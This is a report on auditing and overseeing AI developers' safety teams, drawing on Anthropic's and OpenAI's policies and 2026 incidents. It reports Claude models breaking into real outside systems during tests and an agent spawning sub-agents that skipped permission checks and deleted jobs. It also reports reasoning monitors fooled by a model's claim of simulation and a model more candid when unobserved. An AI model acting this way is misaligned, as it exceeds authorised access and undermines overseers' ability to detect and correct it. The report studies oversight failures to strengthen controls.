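An outside firm can start quickly, brings experience from other companies and looks more independent. But the developer must either share very sensitive material with the firm or restrict what it sees, and a firm that also sells the developer consulting has a reason to be lenient. A company can switch later. The British bank Monzo began with a fully outsourced internal audit team in 2018 and had moved most of the work in-house by 2024.

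Gomez and colleagues prefer a mixture, in which an in-house chief auditor brings in specialists for particular jobs. The chief auditor can withhold the most sensitive evidence and give the specialists summaries or answers to set questions instead. METR worked in roughly this way when it reviewed Anthropic's sabotage report, relying mainly on the company's answers about a detailed list of assumptions. The arrangement protects secrets, but the specialists have to take more on trust, and managers who capture the chief auditor also control what the specialists see.

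### How often to audit

Auditors in most industries review high-risk areas about once a year. This schedule is predictable and affordable, but at an AI developer the findings may be out of date within months. Evidence can also be lost between audits. If a company deletes its logs after 90 days, a yearly audit can examine only about a quarter of the year's uses of an exemption.

Quarterly audits keep up with changes better, but each can take several weeks and pulls safety staff away from their work. Gomez and colleagues would save them for the riskiest areas and the period after a serious incident. For a sudden problem, such as a launch without a required sign-off, auditors can run a quick review that takes six to eight weeks and gives a more limited answer.

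Software can also check controls continuously. This works well for an exemption list, because a program can compare the list with people's actual access every night. The software is expensive to build and handles a lot of sensitive data. Somebody also has to check the software, which Gomez and colleagues acknowledge could create an "infinite regress".

Revising the audit plan takes fewer resources than repeating an audit, since it mostly requires the chief auditor's time. The Standards require a new risk assessment at least once a year. Gomez and colleagues think AI developers should also update the plan during the year, for instance every quarter.

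### What auditors can see

Under the Standards, internal auditors should have unrestricted access to whatever they need. An AI developer has good reason to hesitate to grant this, because an auditor with access to a model's weights is one more person who could leak them.

Less sensitive evidence proves less. Organisation charts and policies are safe to share, but they describe only what a company intends. Detailed procedures show whether a control is well designed, but they could also help an attacker get round it. METR was able to review OpenAI's method for testing whether someone could retrain its gpt-oss-120b model to be dangerous, even though METR did not have the weights.

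An auditor needs interviews and incident records to learn whether staff follow the procedures. Gomez and colleagues cite Boeing's 737 MAX, where audits found that people systematically failed to follow documented procedures. Technical evidence, such as logs and test results, reveals the most but is also the most dangerous to share. A company can limit the danger by restricting how much an auditor sees and for how long, as OpenAI did when Apollo Research examined the reasoning of its o3 and o4-mini models. If the company refuses access altogether, the auditor should state that she can offer only limited assurance.

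Security is a weak reason to stop auditors from reviewing exemptions. An auditor can find out who switched off a filter, when and why without access to the model's weights. Some transcripts will contain dangerous instructions, but she can read those on a monitored machine that prevents copying.

### A worked audit of an exemption list

Suppose a developer's safety team keeps a register of 40 permissions to switch off safeguards. Each entry lists the holder, the safeguard, the task, the approver and an expiry date. An internal auditor who reports to the board examines one quarter. The figures are invented.

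The auditor begins by asking the security team, not the safety team, for every account that can switch off a safeguard. Twelve of the 52 accounts are missing from the register, so an audit based only on the register would have missed them. Most are missing because people changed jobs and kept their access.

Next, the auditor reads the 40 entries. Six permissions have expired but still work. The head of safety approved two for herself. Eleven holders did not use their permission all quarter, so the auditor asks whether they need it.

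She then turns to the usage log, which records 2,400 sessions with a safeguard off. To check whether it is complete, she compares it with the computing bills, which safety staff cannot edit. The bills show 2,500 sessions, so 100 are missing from the log.

The auditor cannot read every transcript, so she picks 150 logged sessions at random. If 2 per cent of all sessions were improper, a sample of this size would have about a 95 per cent chance of including at least one improper session. But any particular session has only about a 6 per cent chance of being picked, so the sample would probably miss a serious abuse that occurred in a single session. She therefore adds 50 sessions that look odd, such as those late at night or after a permission expired.

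She checks each session for a recorded task and an approval valid on that day. A biologist from outside the safety team judges whether the biology transcripts fit the task. Six of the 150 random sessions have no recorded task, which suggests that the share among all sessions is between about 2 and 8 per cent. Of the 50 unusual sessions, two are about a pathogen unrelated to the holder's assignment. There may be an innocent explanation, so she passes both to an investigator who does not work for the head of safety.

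The safety team may correct factual errors in her draft, but she keeps the earlier version so that the board can see what changed. Her report to the board includes these findings:

| Finding | Action | Owner | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 accounts are missing from the register | Remove access that nobody can justify and compare the two lists every night | Head of security | 7 days |
| 6 expired permissions still work | Make access end automatically on the expiry date | Head of security | 30 days |
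| The head of safety approved 2 permissions for herself | Have an executive outside the safety team review both and approve any in future | Board safety committee | 14 days |
| 100 sessions are missing from the log | Find the cause and keep a copy that safety staff cannot edit | Head of infrastructure | 30 days |

After the deadlines, she reruns the same comparisons instead of accepting an assurance that the problems are gone. She has also read transcripts that few others may see, so her own access should be listed in the register, with an expiry date and a reviewer from outside her team.

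### Internal audit at OpenAI and Anthropic

In 2024 Schuett wrote that no frontier developer seemed to have an internal audit function. OpenAI and Anthropic have since recruited for internal audit teams, but it is unclear whether either team checks the company's safety staff.

OpenAI is building its internal audit team "from the ground up", according to its job advertisement *Cybersecurity & Technology Audit Leader*. The work includes AI risks, human oversight, access models and system logs, so an audit like the one above would fit the job. The post is listed under Finance, but the advertisement does not mention the Preparedness Framework or specify whom the head of audit reports to. A second post, advertised in *Operations & Compliance Audit Leader*, involves reviewing compliance programmes and reporting to executives, regulators and the board.

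Both advertisements describe the team as an independent checker and a "trusted advisor". Giving advice can compromise the auditors' independence, because they may later have to judge an access system they helped design. Both also offer equity, which gives the auditors a stake in the company's commercial success. Neither arrangement is unusual at a technology company, but a board that relied on these auditors to challenge a launch would need to take both into account.

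OpenAI wrote in November 2026 that it requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, and another before external release. An auditor could list every model that was put into internal use or released and check that the required review came before each step.

The clearest evidence at Anthropic concerns financial controls. *Head of IT SOX*, a job advertisement removed in May 2026, refers to an "Internal Audit SOX team". SOX is the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, an American law on the accuracy of listed companies' accounts. According to Anthropic, the person in the post reports on compliance to the company's leadership, board and audit committee. Another advertisement, *Head of Business Controls*, links similar work to a planned stock market listing. Each recruit would lead a compliance programme from within internal audit, so someone else would have to check that programme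 independently.

A separate security compliance team at Anthropic "holds the company accountable to its security and control commitments" and is working towards continuous checks. It belongs to the security organisation, which also controls access to the weights, so it lacks the independence the auditors' Standards require.

Gomez and colleagues point out that Google, Meta and Microsoft are listed companies, for which internal audit is standard. That alone does not mean their auditors examine AI safety teams. A published audit charter would help show whether a company's auditors do so if it stated who can dismiss the chief auditor and whether she may audit the safety framework and the exemptions from it.

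## What AI companies' policies say about checking their own overseers

Under their safety frameworks, Anthropic and OpenAI both leave the final decision on a model to senior executives. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer makes that decision jointly with the chief executive, while OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group only gives advice.

The table compares version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy, in force since July 2026, with OpenAI's April 2025 framework. It also includes the arrangements each company has announced since.

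| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | The company's leadership, after advice from the Safety Advisory Group |
| Who is above them | The board, most of whose members the Long-Term Benefit Trust can elect and remove | The board and its Safety and Security Committee |
| Who receives complaints about the overseers | The officer or another executive, and a board member if the complaint is about the officer | The company's general procedure for raising concerns |
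| Outside review | A yearly check of procedure, a full review of some Risk Reports, and METR staff with inside access | Assessors from four organisations, with limits on which employees they may contact freely |
| Stated exemptions | Trusted users may work without some filters | Controlled tests in which models try to break out of containment |
| Internal use | Covered if a model's risks significantly exceed those already reported | Covered "in some cases", with monitoring of all internal models that use tools |

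### The Responsible Scaling Officer

Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. Company experts draft it, and colleagues look for weaknesses. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether the assessment is good enough and whether the company's plans for its models can go ahead. They then send their decision to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, along with the report and the internal criticism.

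The two executives can approve a report alone unless the argument that competitors' models already pose similar risks plays a major role in Anthropic's decision to proceed with a dangerous model. In that case, the board and the trust must also approve the report in advance. The policy does not specify who judges whether the role was "major".

The officer also interprets the policy, proposes changes to it with the chief executive, and checks whether the work has enough resources. If an engineer complains that the company released a model without a test the policy requires, the complaint may go to the officer who approved the release. That officer can then rule that the policy did not require the test.

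Anthropic lets staff bypass the officer, and it accepts anonymous reports. The company must investigate promptly and document its findings. Every quarter it must update the board on reports of possible breaches, including those it could not substantiate, so the directors should learn about a complaint even if the officer dismissed it. They may still hear only the officer's side, because the policy does not specify who investigates or require the board to hear from the person who complained.

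The policy also has no special rule for complaints about the chief executive, although it has one for complaints about the officer. A separate policy on reporting breaches may fill some of this gap. Anthropic updated it in early 2026 to add reporting channels and a way for employees to ask informally whether something breaks the rules.

Anthropic has given the officer's job to co-founders, first Sam McCandlish and then, from October 2024, Jared Kaplan. According to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* (2026), each had more than 242 million shares at the end of September 2026, including some options. A holding of that size was worth about $24 billion at the share price on 30 November. The founders have promised to give away 80 per cent of their wealth, which reduces but does not remove their personal interest in the share price.

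The rules for outside reviewers are much stricter. The reviewing organisation, the people who work on the review and their superiors may not have a financial interest in Anthropic. Neither McCandlish nor Kaplan could meet that standard. A large shareholding does not make an officer bear the harm a model could do to outsiders, as with the earlier example of the overseer who keeps the profit.

### How much the Long-Term Benefit Trust can do

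The trust is the main check on these two executives, and Anthropic strengthened it in April 2026. Besides the power to demand outside reviews, the trustees gained the right to approve the reviewers and to receive regular briefings. The board only has to consult the trustees about changes to the policy, so they cannot veto a weaker version.

The trust's greatest power is over the board. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed before the company sold shares to the public, the trust has general authority to elect and remove a majority of the directors. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* (2026) explains that the trust cannot dismiss the chief executive directly. It would have to find directors willing to do so.

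That may be difficult. According to HeadTopics' *Anthropic IPO Filings Detail Governance Structure and Public Benefit Trust* (2026), the trust alone elects three directors. Other shareholders elect another three, and the founders hold a majority of those votes. The trust nominates a seventh director, who could break a tie, but it can appoint or remove that person only if the board's nominating committee agrees. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026) reports that the committee includes Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and the sister of its chief executive, Dario Amodei.

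Suppose the trust's three directors vote to dismiss the chief executive after a safety failure, but the founders' three directors and the seventh director vote against it. The motion fails by four to three. The trust can replace the seventh director only with the consent of a committee that includes the chief executive's sister.

In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the commentator Mowshowitz (2026) reads the filing as letting the founders and employees together overrule the trust. He also thinks the trust looks like a good body for governance but not for AI safety. Anthropic's board has a separate safety and risk committee, whose members in October 2026 were the chief executive of the drug company Novartis and a former White House official. Like the trustees, they depend on the staff for technical evidence.

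Anthropic's employees may be better able to notice a misleading report. At least 200 of them receive each Risk Report without redactions, and all staff with regular clearance receive a version with few redactions. Until July 2026, Anthropic's policy committed it to giving all staff with regular clearance the complete report. Anthropic narrowed the group because some information was highly sensitive and the company was growing. The change lowers the risk of a leak, but fewer people can now compare the company's conclusions with all its evidence.

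### When outside review is compulsory

Whether a Risk Report needs a full outside review depends on judgements about whether it covers a "highly capable" model and whether its redactions are significant. Redactions are significant if they prevent a reader from judging whether the company's conclusions are right. The officer, the chief executive, the board and the trust can each decide that redactions are significant. This rule is sensible because an executive cannot avoid a review just by calling the redactions minor.

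The decision that a model is highly capable is less widely shared. A model counts as highly capable only if Anthropic concludes that it crosses the company's threshold for automated AI research. Anthropic considers the threshold met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. It also considers the threshold met if the pace of AI progress has doubled, or Anthropic expects it to, and automation plausibly accounts for much of the increase. In the policy's example, the effective scale of AI training normally grows ninefold in a year, so two years' progress in one year would mean 81-fold growth.

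This leaves a lot to judgement, as an outside review of the August 2026 Risk Report showed. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) drew on a private version of the report and other confidential data. METR agreed with Anthropic that the company's models posed a low catastrophic risk in mid-July, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold.

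The public report put the acceleration at "less than a factor of 2". *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the private report's figures. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations still leaned towards thinking Anthropic had not crossed the threshold by then. Because the estimate is so close to 2, a small change in method could determine whether a review is compulsory.

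Anthropic had also just changed the definition, specifying in July 2026 that steady or slowing overall progress would not meet the threshold, even if progress were dramatically faster than it would have been without AI. The company argued that such a trend need not lead to further acceleration, which is what the threshold is meant to detect. The argument is reasonable, but the chief executive and the officer propose changes to a definition that helps determine when outsiders must review their decisions.

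On 10 November, Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and on what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed in current ones. A document dated 9 November had said that Anthropic's newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not seem to meet the threshold, though the company was uncertain.

Zinner points out that both statements can be true, since one is about a single model and the other is about the direction of the company's research. But it is then unclear whether outside review is now compulsory, because the rule applies to a report that covers a highly capable model, and the filing does not identify one. The Responsible Scaling Officer interprets the policy, so the officer could decide whether outsiders must review the officer's own approvals. The trust can avoid this problem by asking for a review whether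 or not the policy requires one.

An outside review may also come too late to affect a decision. Anthropic sends the report to reviewers within a week of giving it to the board and the trust, and asks for public comments within 30 days. The comments could therefore come 37 days after the board receives the report, when executives have already approved the plans. Anthropic says it will try to have reviews finished before the board and the trust consider a report, and may later require this.

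The yearly review of procedure is less likely to find a bad judgement. Anthropic checked its own compliance in 2024 and found four shortfalls. In one, it finished a round of tests three days after a three-month deadline. In another, some tests left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability. A reviewer could find the first problem by checking dates, but the second takes technical knowledge to find and matters more, because a weak test can make a dangerous model look safe. Anthropic judged that none of the shortfalls posed more than minimal risk. It also extended the deadline to six months, explaining that the extra time would prevent rushed work.

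### Exemptions and internal use

Anthropic's policy lets trusted users who are subject to access controls work without the classifiers that screen for help with chemical and biological weapons. It does not specify who reviews these permissions. Review matters because permissions can reach the wrong people, as they did with Anthropic's contractors.

Anthropic recommends that companies reaching the automated research threshold have much stronger controls, so that even malicious insiders with the highest level of access cannot use a model to cause a catastrophe. This would probably require an internal usage policy, and restrictions or monitoring to prevent employees from getting round it. Anthropic explicitly counts the chief executive and the most privileged technical staff among those employees.

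This is the policy's clearest statement that nobody should be exempt from oversight, but it is a recommendation for the whole industry, and Anthropic does not commit to following it alone. The company's own plan is to reach a state it calls "eyes on everything", in which it keeps logs of all critical AI development and uses AI to search them for security threats and suspicious behaviour by insiders.

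Logs would help expose abuse, but only if someone independent can act on them. Suppose the system flags a senior executive for removing a filter without recording a reason. If the alert goes to a security team that reports to that executive, the company may have a record of the abuse and still do nothing. The policy does not specify who would receive such an alert. It also does not specify whether safety staff could edit or delete the logs, which an auditor would need to know.

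Using AI to search the logs also means that the models being checked may help produce the evidence about their own safety. Anthropic's policy says that AI systems could eventually manipulate that evidence. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) nevertheless includes a review by Claude of the assessment of whether the company's models are misaligned, meaning they pursue goals their developers did not intend. Claude may notice mistakes that people missed, but its approval is not independent evidence that Claude is safe.

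Anthropic's rules on internal use cover some models that are never released to the public. A Risk Report must include an internal model if the company decides the model poses significantly greater risks than those in earlier reports, through misalignment or by automating research. This always applies to a model that does large-scale research without human involvement. If Anthropic identifies such a model between reports, it has 30 days to publish an analysis.

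The rule still lets Anthropic start using the model before anyone outside the company has seen the analysis. The next Risk Report must explain how Anthropic made the decision and whether it still looks reasonable. This makes executives account for the decision afterwards, but they also approve the report.

In November 2026 Anthropic added a 14-day delay before it uses a new frontier model to improve future models, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). In the essay announcing the delay, Amodei recommended 60 to 90 days and said Anthropic might lengthen its own over time. Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company hopes to formalise its voluntary steps. Two weeks could give staff time to find an obvious problem, but it is less than half the time Anthropic gives outside reviewers to comment on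 a report.

A rule on internal use is also weaker if no law enforces it. Anthropic keeps a separate compliance framework for legal requirements such as California's SB 53, a law on the most capable AI models. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports a claim by Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode that this framework has no binding provisions on internal deployment. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), Mowshowitz complains that Anthropic has one document for the law and another "for real". Separating them can be legitimate, since a company may want to promise more than the law requires. But if Calvin is right, Anthropic could break its own rule on internal models without violating its compliance framework.

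### OpenAI's advisory group and a dispute over wording

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group only makes recommendations, so it has less formal power than Anthropic's officer. Under the April 2025 framework, the chief executive or their designee can accept risks that the group thinks are too high, although the board can reverse the decision.

This keeps advice separate from the decision. If the group recommends more tests and the chief executive launches the model anyway, the directors can see who took the risk. At Anthropic, the officer shares responsibility for the decision, which gives the officer more influence but also a reason to defend it later. OpenAI's system works only if the directors find out about the disagreement, and the chief executive can avoid an open disagreement by discouraging the group from objecting.

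Neither arrangement settles who decides what an unclear rule means. This became a problem in February 2026, when OpenAI released the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex and treated it as having "High" cybersecurity capability under the framework. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that this rating required safeguards against misalignment and that OpenAI had released the model without them. It argued that this broke both California's law and OpenAI's own policy.

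OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous and that it had intended to require those safeguards only if a model with High cybersecurity capability could also work autonomously for long periods. It said it was confident it had complied with the law.

OpenAI may well have described its intention correctly, but it wrote the rule, interpreted it and judged whether it had complied. Its board could have settled what the rule meant, preferably before the release. California's attorney general could have taken the case to court, because state law requires large developers to follow the frameworks they publish. The Midas Project could do no more than accuse the company publicly.

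A company can prevent some of these disputes by recording how it interprets an unclear rule before it knows whether a model will pass. It could publish the interpretation and require the board to approve any later change. If OpenAI had written down in advance that the safeguards applied only to models with long-term autonomy, critics could have argued that the rule was too weak, but they would have found it harder to accuse the company of changing it to fit the model.

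### Policies that companies can rewrite

Companies can also change a rule openly, as Anthropic did with its commitment to pause if its safeguards were inadequate. GovAI traces that commitment to the first version of the policy. In version 3.0, from February 2026, Anthropic separated what it would do alone from what it thought the whole industry should do. It argued that if a careful company paused while others continued, the least careful developers would set the pace.

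Anthropic now commits to delay only in certain competitive situations. One is when it has or will soon have a highly capable model, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close behind. It will then delay as needed until it has a strong argument that it has contained the catastrophic risk, but only while it believes it has a significant lead. The company also says it would strongly consider pausing in other circumstances. An overseer who wants to stop a launch therefore has less support from the policy than before, since executives can answer that a competitor is close and the commitment does not apply.

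Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), calls the new version a plan of action instead of a set of commitments, and thinks it ultimately rests on trust because Anthropic can change it at any time. An Anthropic employee, writing in a personal capacity in *responsible scaling policy v3* (2026), defends the new version by pointing out that the company could always revise the policy, and that earlier versions specifically warned it might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones.

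Both are right that the company can change the rules. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the officer propose a change, and the board approves it after consulting the trust. The company must publish the new version, with a list of changes, by the day it takes effect. It issued four further versions between February and July 2026. Outsiders can therefore notice when Anthropic weakens a rule, but they may have no time to object before the change takes effect.

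Some rules for overseers should be harder to change than others. Technical definitions may need frequent updates as models improve, but the rule that complaints about the officer go to a board member does not. The officer should have no part in proposing to weaken that rule. Anthropic could require the trust's consent to change the rules on complaints, outside review and the officer's powers, and let the board update the rest.

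### Judging a company by its published policy

A grader who reads only a company's published policy can check whether it has a complaints procedure, promises outside review and covers internal models. Comparing companies this way takes little work, and it can embarrass one that has left out an obvious protection. But a company can earn credit for wording alone. For example, Anthropic's requirement for a full outside review would have earned credit from February 2026, although the company had not yet designated any model that would make such a review compulsory.

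The METR review shows how much a grader relying on the public Risk Report could miss. METR, which saw the private version, thought the public one understated the acceleration. According to Zinner, Anthropic's redactions also kept METR from publishing forecasts for future models, the kind of evidence the company relied on in November when it decided it had met the threshold.

Closer access helps, but the company still controls part of what the public learns. Anthropic has agreed to give six METR employees access similar to that of its own risk assessment team, according to Punto Informatico's *Anthropic sceglie METR per la valutazione dei modelli Claude* (2026). The company cannot prevent METR from publishing its analysis, but it can ask for redactions in categories agreed in advance, such as user data and details of the models' architecture.

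A grader could learn more about what a company does in practice by asking for numbers that its policy does not contain. These include how many complaints the company received in the past year, how many it upheld, how many concerned the overseers themselves, and how often the chief executive overrode safety advice. If a company reported no overrides, its executives might be cautious, or its advisers might have learned not to object. To find out which, someone would have to read the advisers' drafts and speak to them without their managers present.

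## Two oversight failures at Anthropic and how they came to light

In 2026 Anthropic disclosed two failures that it had taken months to notice and that nobody could have found by reading its policies. In the first, an exemption from its biological-weapons filter covered about 50,000 outside contractors. In the second, models taking security tests broke into the systems of real organisations.

### An exemption that also removed the record

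In May 2025, Anthropic first released models with classifiers that block help with biological weapons. From then until April 2026, the classifiers did not run on the company's human feedback platforms, where people employed through outside vendors talk to models and rate their answers. Anthropic described the lapse in its August 2026 Risk Report. The roughly 50,000 people with access generated about 133 million exchanges, according to The Next Web, and the vast majority of these people could hold open-ended conversations.

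The vendors vetted these people, but Anthropic acknowledged that many vendors had no screening that could stop even someone who wanted to make a known chemical or biological weapon. It added in a footnote that, before April 2026, such a person could probably have got a job at one of the vendors, for example as a red-teamer.

A software flag meant only for internal use caused the lapse because it applied to all the vendors' traffic. The flag also switched off the log of what the classifiers would have caught, which did more to hide the lapse.

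If a contractor asks how to culture a pathogen, the classifier normally blocks the answer and records an alert for a reviewer. If an exemption switches off only the blocking, the contractor gets an answer, but the reviewer still receives the alert and can ask what the task was. If the exemption also switches off the alert, the reviewer's queue contains nothing from that platform, just as it would if all 50,000 people had behaved perfectly, so the reviewer has no reason to investigate.

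Someone therefore has to become suspicious for another reason, then search the raw conversations, if the company has kept them, using a new classifier that also makes mistakes. By then the contractor may have left with the answer months earlier.

The simplest protection is to make logging a separate setting that no exemption can change. A company can also plant a fault, as in Rahman's model of monitoring, by having someone outside the safety team send a forbidden request through each exempt channel and check whether an alert arrives. One such request in May 2025 would have exposed the lapse if the sender had thought to try the feedback platforms.

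That is a real limitation, because Anthropic overlooked the platforms entirely in its February 2026 Risk Report. An outside review by METR (2026) criticised that report's section on automated research, a different subject. In August, Anthropic raised its February risk rating for known chemical and biological weapons from "very low" to "low". It also wrote that the discovery made other, similar problems more likely.

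### What the later search could establish

Anthropic used its own model Claude Sonnet 5 to scan every message people sent on the platforms during the affected period. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, who used the same infrastructure, and 378 came from deliberate red-teaming. Staff read the remaining 62 and a random sample of 30 from the red-teaming.

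They found no clearly concerning misuse, although a handful of conversations could have had both harmless and harmful uses. Anthropic thinks the lapse is very unlikely to have raised the risk of an attack, partly because most conversations were short. rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) summarises the reasoning that an attacker would need sustained help over weeks. Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi (2026), is less sure in *Anthropic Risk Report*, since an attacker stuck on one step might need only one good answer.

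The search is fairly reassuring about ordinary contractors, because staff read all of their flagged transcripts. It is less reassuring about red-teamers, even though Anthropic had named a red-teaming job as a way for an attacker to gain access.

**Illustration 6. A small sample can miss a few abusers.** Suppose that 5 of the 378 red-teaming transcripts came from people who used the job as cover for abuse. A random sample of 30 would have about a one in three chance of including any of them. If it did, the reader would still have to recognise the abuse in a conversation that was supposed to be about weapons. Reading the other 348 transcripts would have been a small job compared with scanning 133 million exchanges.

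The 757 transcripts from Anthropic's own teams are not among the 92 that The Next Web lists as read by staff. Most or all of them were probably legitimate tests. But if Anthropic set them aside because its own employees had sent them, without checking what the employees had asked, it would also have cleared an employee who was misusing an exemption.

In another incident from the August report, an Anthropic employee gave an AI agent an open-ended task on a computing cluster with very sensitive resources. The company was not logging this employee's use of AI. Because of old instructions, the agent started further agents that skipped permission checks, and one of them deleted a large number of other jobs. Anthropic believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs. As rud.is points out, the company cannot confirm that the deletion was a mistake because it has no monitoring record.

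### Evaluations that reached real organisations

The second failure happened during tests of whether models can break into computers. Developers usually run such tests in a closed network with fictional targets and switch off the safeguards that would make the model refuse. In this case, a partner company had built the tests. Claude was told that it had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open.

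In four incidents, Claude models gained unauthorised access to real outside systems. In the most serious, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 systems installed, then used credentials leaked from one of them to enter a security company's database. Anthropic (2026) found no sign that the models were pursuing goals beyond the exercise or trying to hide what they had done, but still called the incidents serious and the behaviour misaligned.

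The testers needed the exemption from safeguards, but it was safe only while the network was closed. Anthropic thinks the cyber classifiers on one of its released models would have blocked the three incidents it has studied in depth. The tests ran without those classifiers, and apparently nobody had confirmed that the network was closed.

### How Anthropic found the incidents

Anthropic began to review its evaluation transcripts on 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure. Casar (2026), a member of the United States Congress, set out this timeline in a letter to Anthropic on 2 September. The earliest incident then known dated from April, so it had gone unnoticed for about three months. Casar saw nothing in Anthropic's answers to suggest that the company's own systems would ever have caught it.

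The first search covered about 141,000 transcripts in which Anthropic believed Claude could have reached the internet. Anthropic wanted to disclose any incidents quickly, so it relied on an AI agent to search the transcripts. Anthropic announced three incidents on 30 July, a week after starting the search.

The search had missed a set of transcripts from runs that also had internet access. Anthropic noticed them in August while gathering material for METR's planned independent investigation. They contained a fourth incident, from January, which had gone unnoticed for about seven months. In his September letter, Casar was still asking whether Anthropic could confirm that there had been only three.

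Preparing for an outside investigation by METR led Anthropic to discover an error in its own search before METR had begun. People check their records more carefully when someone else is about to read them.

Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, including all those from its Frontier Red Team and many from training and from tests unrelated to security. It first scanned them for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and picked out 9.2 million. Claude reviewed these and found the same four incidents, but no others of similar or worse severity.

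This is much better evidence than the July search. Finding all four known incidents suggests that the method works, but a method that catches only half of all incidents would still find all four about one time in 16. The known incidents may also have been the easiest to spot. And Anthropic decided what counted as similar severity, so outsiders cannot tell how many lesser cases it left out.

Routine monitoring had little chance of catching any of this. According to rud.is, all the incidents occurred in a category of internal traffic of which one monitor read only 0.2 per cent. If a model takes 1,000 steps in a test, such a monitor reads two of them on average, and those two may look innocent. Anthropic announced in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, a post of 31 August, that it had extended monitoring to most other internal use of its frontier agents and was building controls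 to stop employees from accidentally running agents with weaker protections.

More monitoring will not necessarily catch a model that persuasively justifies its actions. Anthropic tested new monitors, which read a model's written reasoning, on transcripts of the incidents. They would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model kept writing that it was in a simulation and the monitors treated this as true. Monitors that block actions as they happen reliably caught the behaviour.

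### The explanation Anthropic withdrew

Anthropic's staff had made much the same mistake as the monitor. In July, the company said the incidents were closer to operational failures than to a fault in the models. Claude seemed to have attacked real targets because it believed they were simulated, and the main evidence for this was that Claude had said so in its reasoning.

Later experiments undermined this account. Anthropic re-ran Mythos 5 from points during the incident and edited the evidence to make it clearer that the internet was real. The model acknowledged possible harm more often, but it usually carried on and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic concluded that the model's reasoning was biased towards finishing the task. It also admitted that it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based only on what Claude said.

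The first explanation suited Anthropic because a badly configured network is easier to fix than a reckless model, and because a partner had built the tests. But Anthropic had only a week to look, so it may not have chosen the explanation for those reasons. Its staff also kept investigating after the public had an answer in July and then published a less flattering one, which suggests that the company cared about more than its reputation.

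Anthropic had told Casar that the safeguards on its released models would have prevented the behaviour. He replied that nobody outside the company could evaluate this claim without the logs. Anthropic had also not answered his question about whether anyone had noticed strange network traffic before 23 July, or who was responsible for reviewing it. If nobody was responsible, the tests had a review gap that a longer search of transcripts would not close.

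Anthropic has since met part of this demand. It published the Mythos 5 transcript, from the most damaging of the four incidents, and gave METR access to other transcripts and to employees for an initial eight weeks. Outsiders can now check Anthropic's account of that incident, but they still depend on Anthropic and METR for the other three.

### A Claude model reviews the Risk Report

An instance of Mythos 5 wrote the Claude review in the August Risk Report. Anthropic gave it access to internal Slack channels, documents and code, and asked it whether the draft misrepresented, omitted or unnecessarily hid anything the company knew. The review took 24 minutes.

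Claude first pointed out that it was a Claude model reviewing an assessment of Claude models. It called the section it reviewed candid and largely faithful to the record, then made three criticisms. One part was "more reassuring than the full record supports". A system for keeping certain material out of the training data had failed repeatedly, and some tests had leaked into that data. Anthropic had also hidden an entire incident that Claude considered among the most informative about whether the company's models were misaligned, when it could have published a less detailed version.

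Anthropic called the criticisms fair and published them, but the hidden incident remained undisclosed. The company wrote that, with more time, it would have been worthwhile to address the first two criticisms in more detail.

Without the review, readers would not know how important Claude considered the hidden incident, or that senior people had disagreed about the misalignment rating. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that Anthropic raised that rating from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents. Anthropic added that its own arguments probably still supported "very low". A model does not have to worry about its career when it reveals such a disagreement, as an employee might.

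But Anthropic trained the reviewer, wrote its instructions, chose what it could read and decided what to publish. Anthropic also later found that the reviewer, Mythos 5, seemed to be an outlier among its models for biased reasoning and recklessness. When questioned about the security incident, Mythos 5 admitted possible harm more readily if told that no outside observer would see its answers. Reviewing a document is a different task from attacking a network, and the review was openly critical in places. Mythos 5 was still a poor choice for a review that outsiders would read, because it may be less candid in front of them.

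The same difficulty affects Anthropic's searches, which also relied on Claude models. No team of people could have read so many transcripts, so using a model was sensible. But if Claude models share a blind spot, a second Claude may repeat the first one's mistake. Anthropic could measure this by adding transcripts with known problems to the scan and having another developer's model read a sample.

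### What silence from other developers means

Anthropic deserves credit for publicly disclosing these failures. Mowshowitz thinks it did not have to disclose much of what is in the August report, and he expected mistakes at least as bad. The company also corrected an old rating, withdrew an explanation that favoured it, and kept searching after its first announcement.

Anthropic's ordinary controls have a much poorer record. A search prompted by a competitor's disclosure found the first three security incidents, and preparation for METR's investigation led to the fourth. The agent that skipped its permission checks came to light because of the jobs it deleted. In April, an outside tip alerted Anthropic to contractors who had exploited a flaw to obtain an access key. For about two weeks, the key let them use Claude Mythos Preview, one of the company's most capable models, without the biological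 filter. Anthropic cut off the access within 90 minutes of learning about it.

In another example, the filters that should have kept certain transcripts out of the training data were misconfigured for several generations of models. Anthropic discovered this only while investigating something else. thezvi questions the company's claim that it would detect a badly misbehaving model, asking, "are you sure you would notice?"

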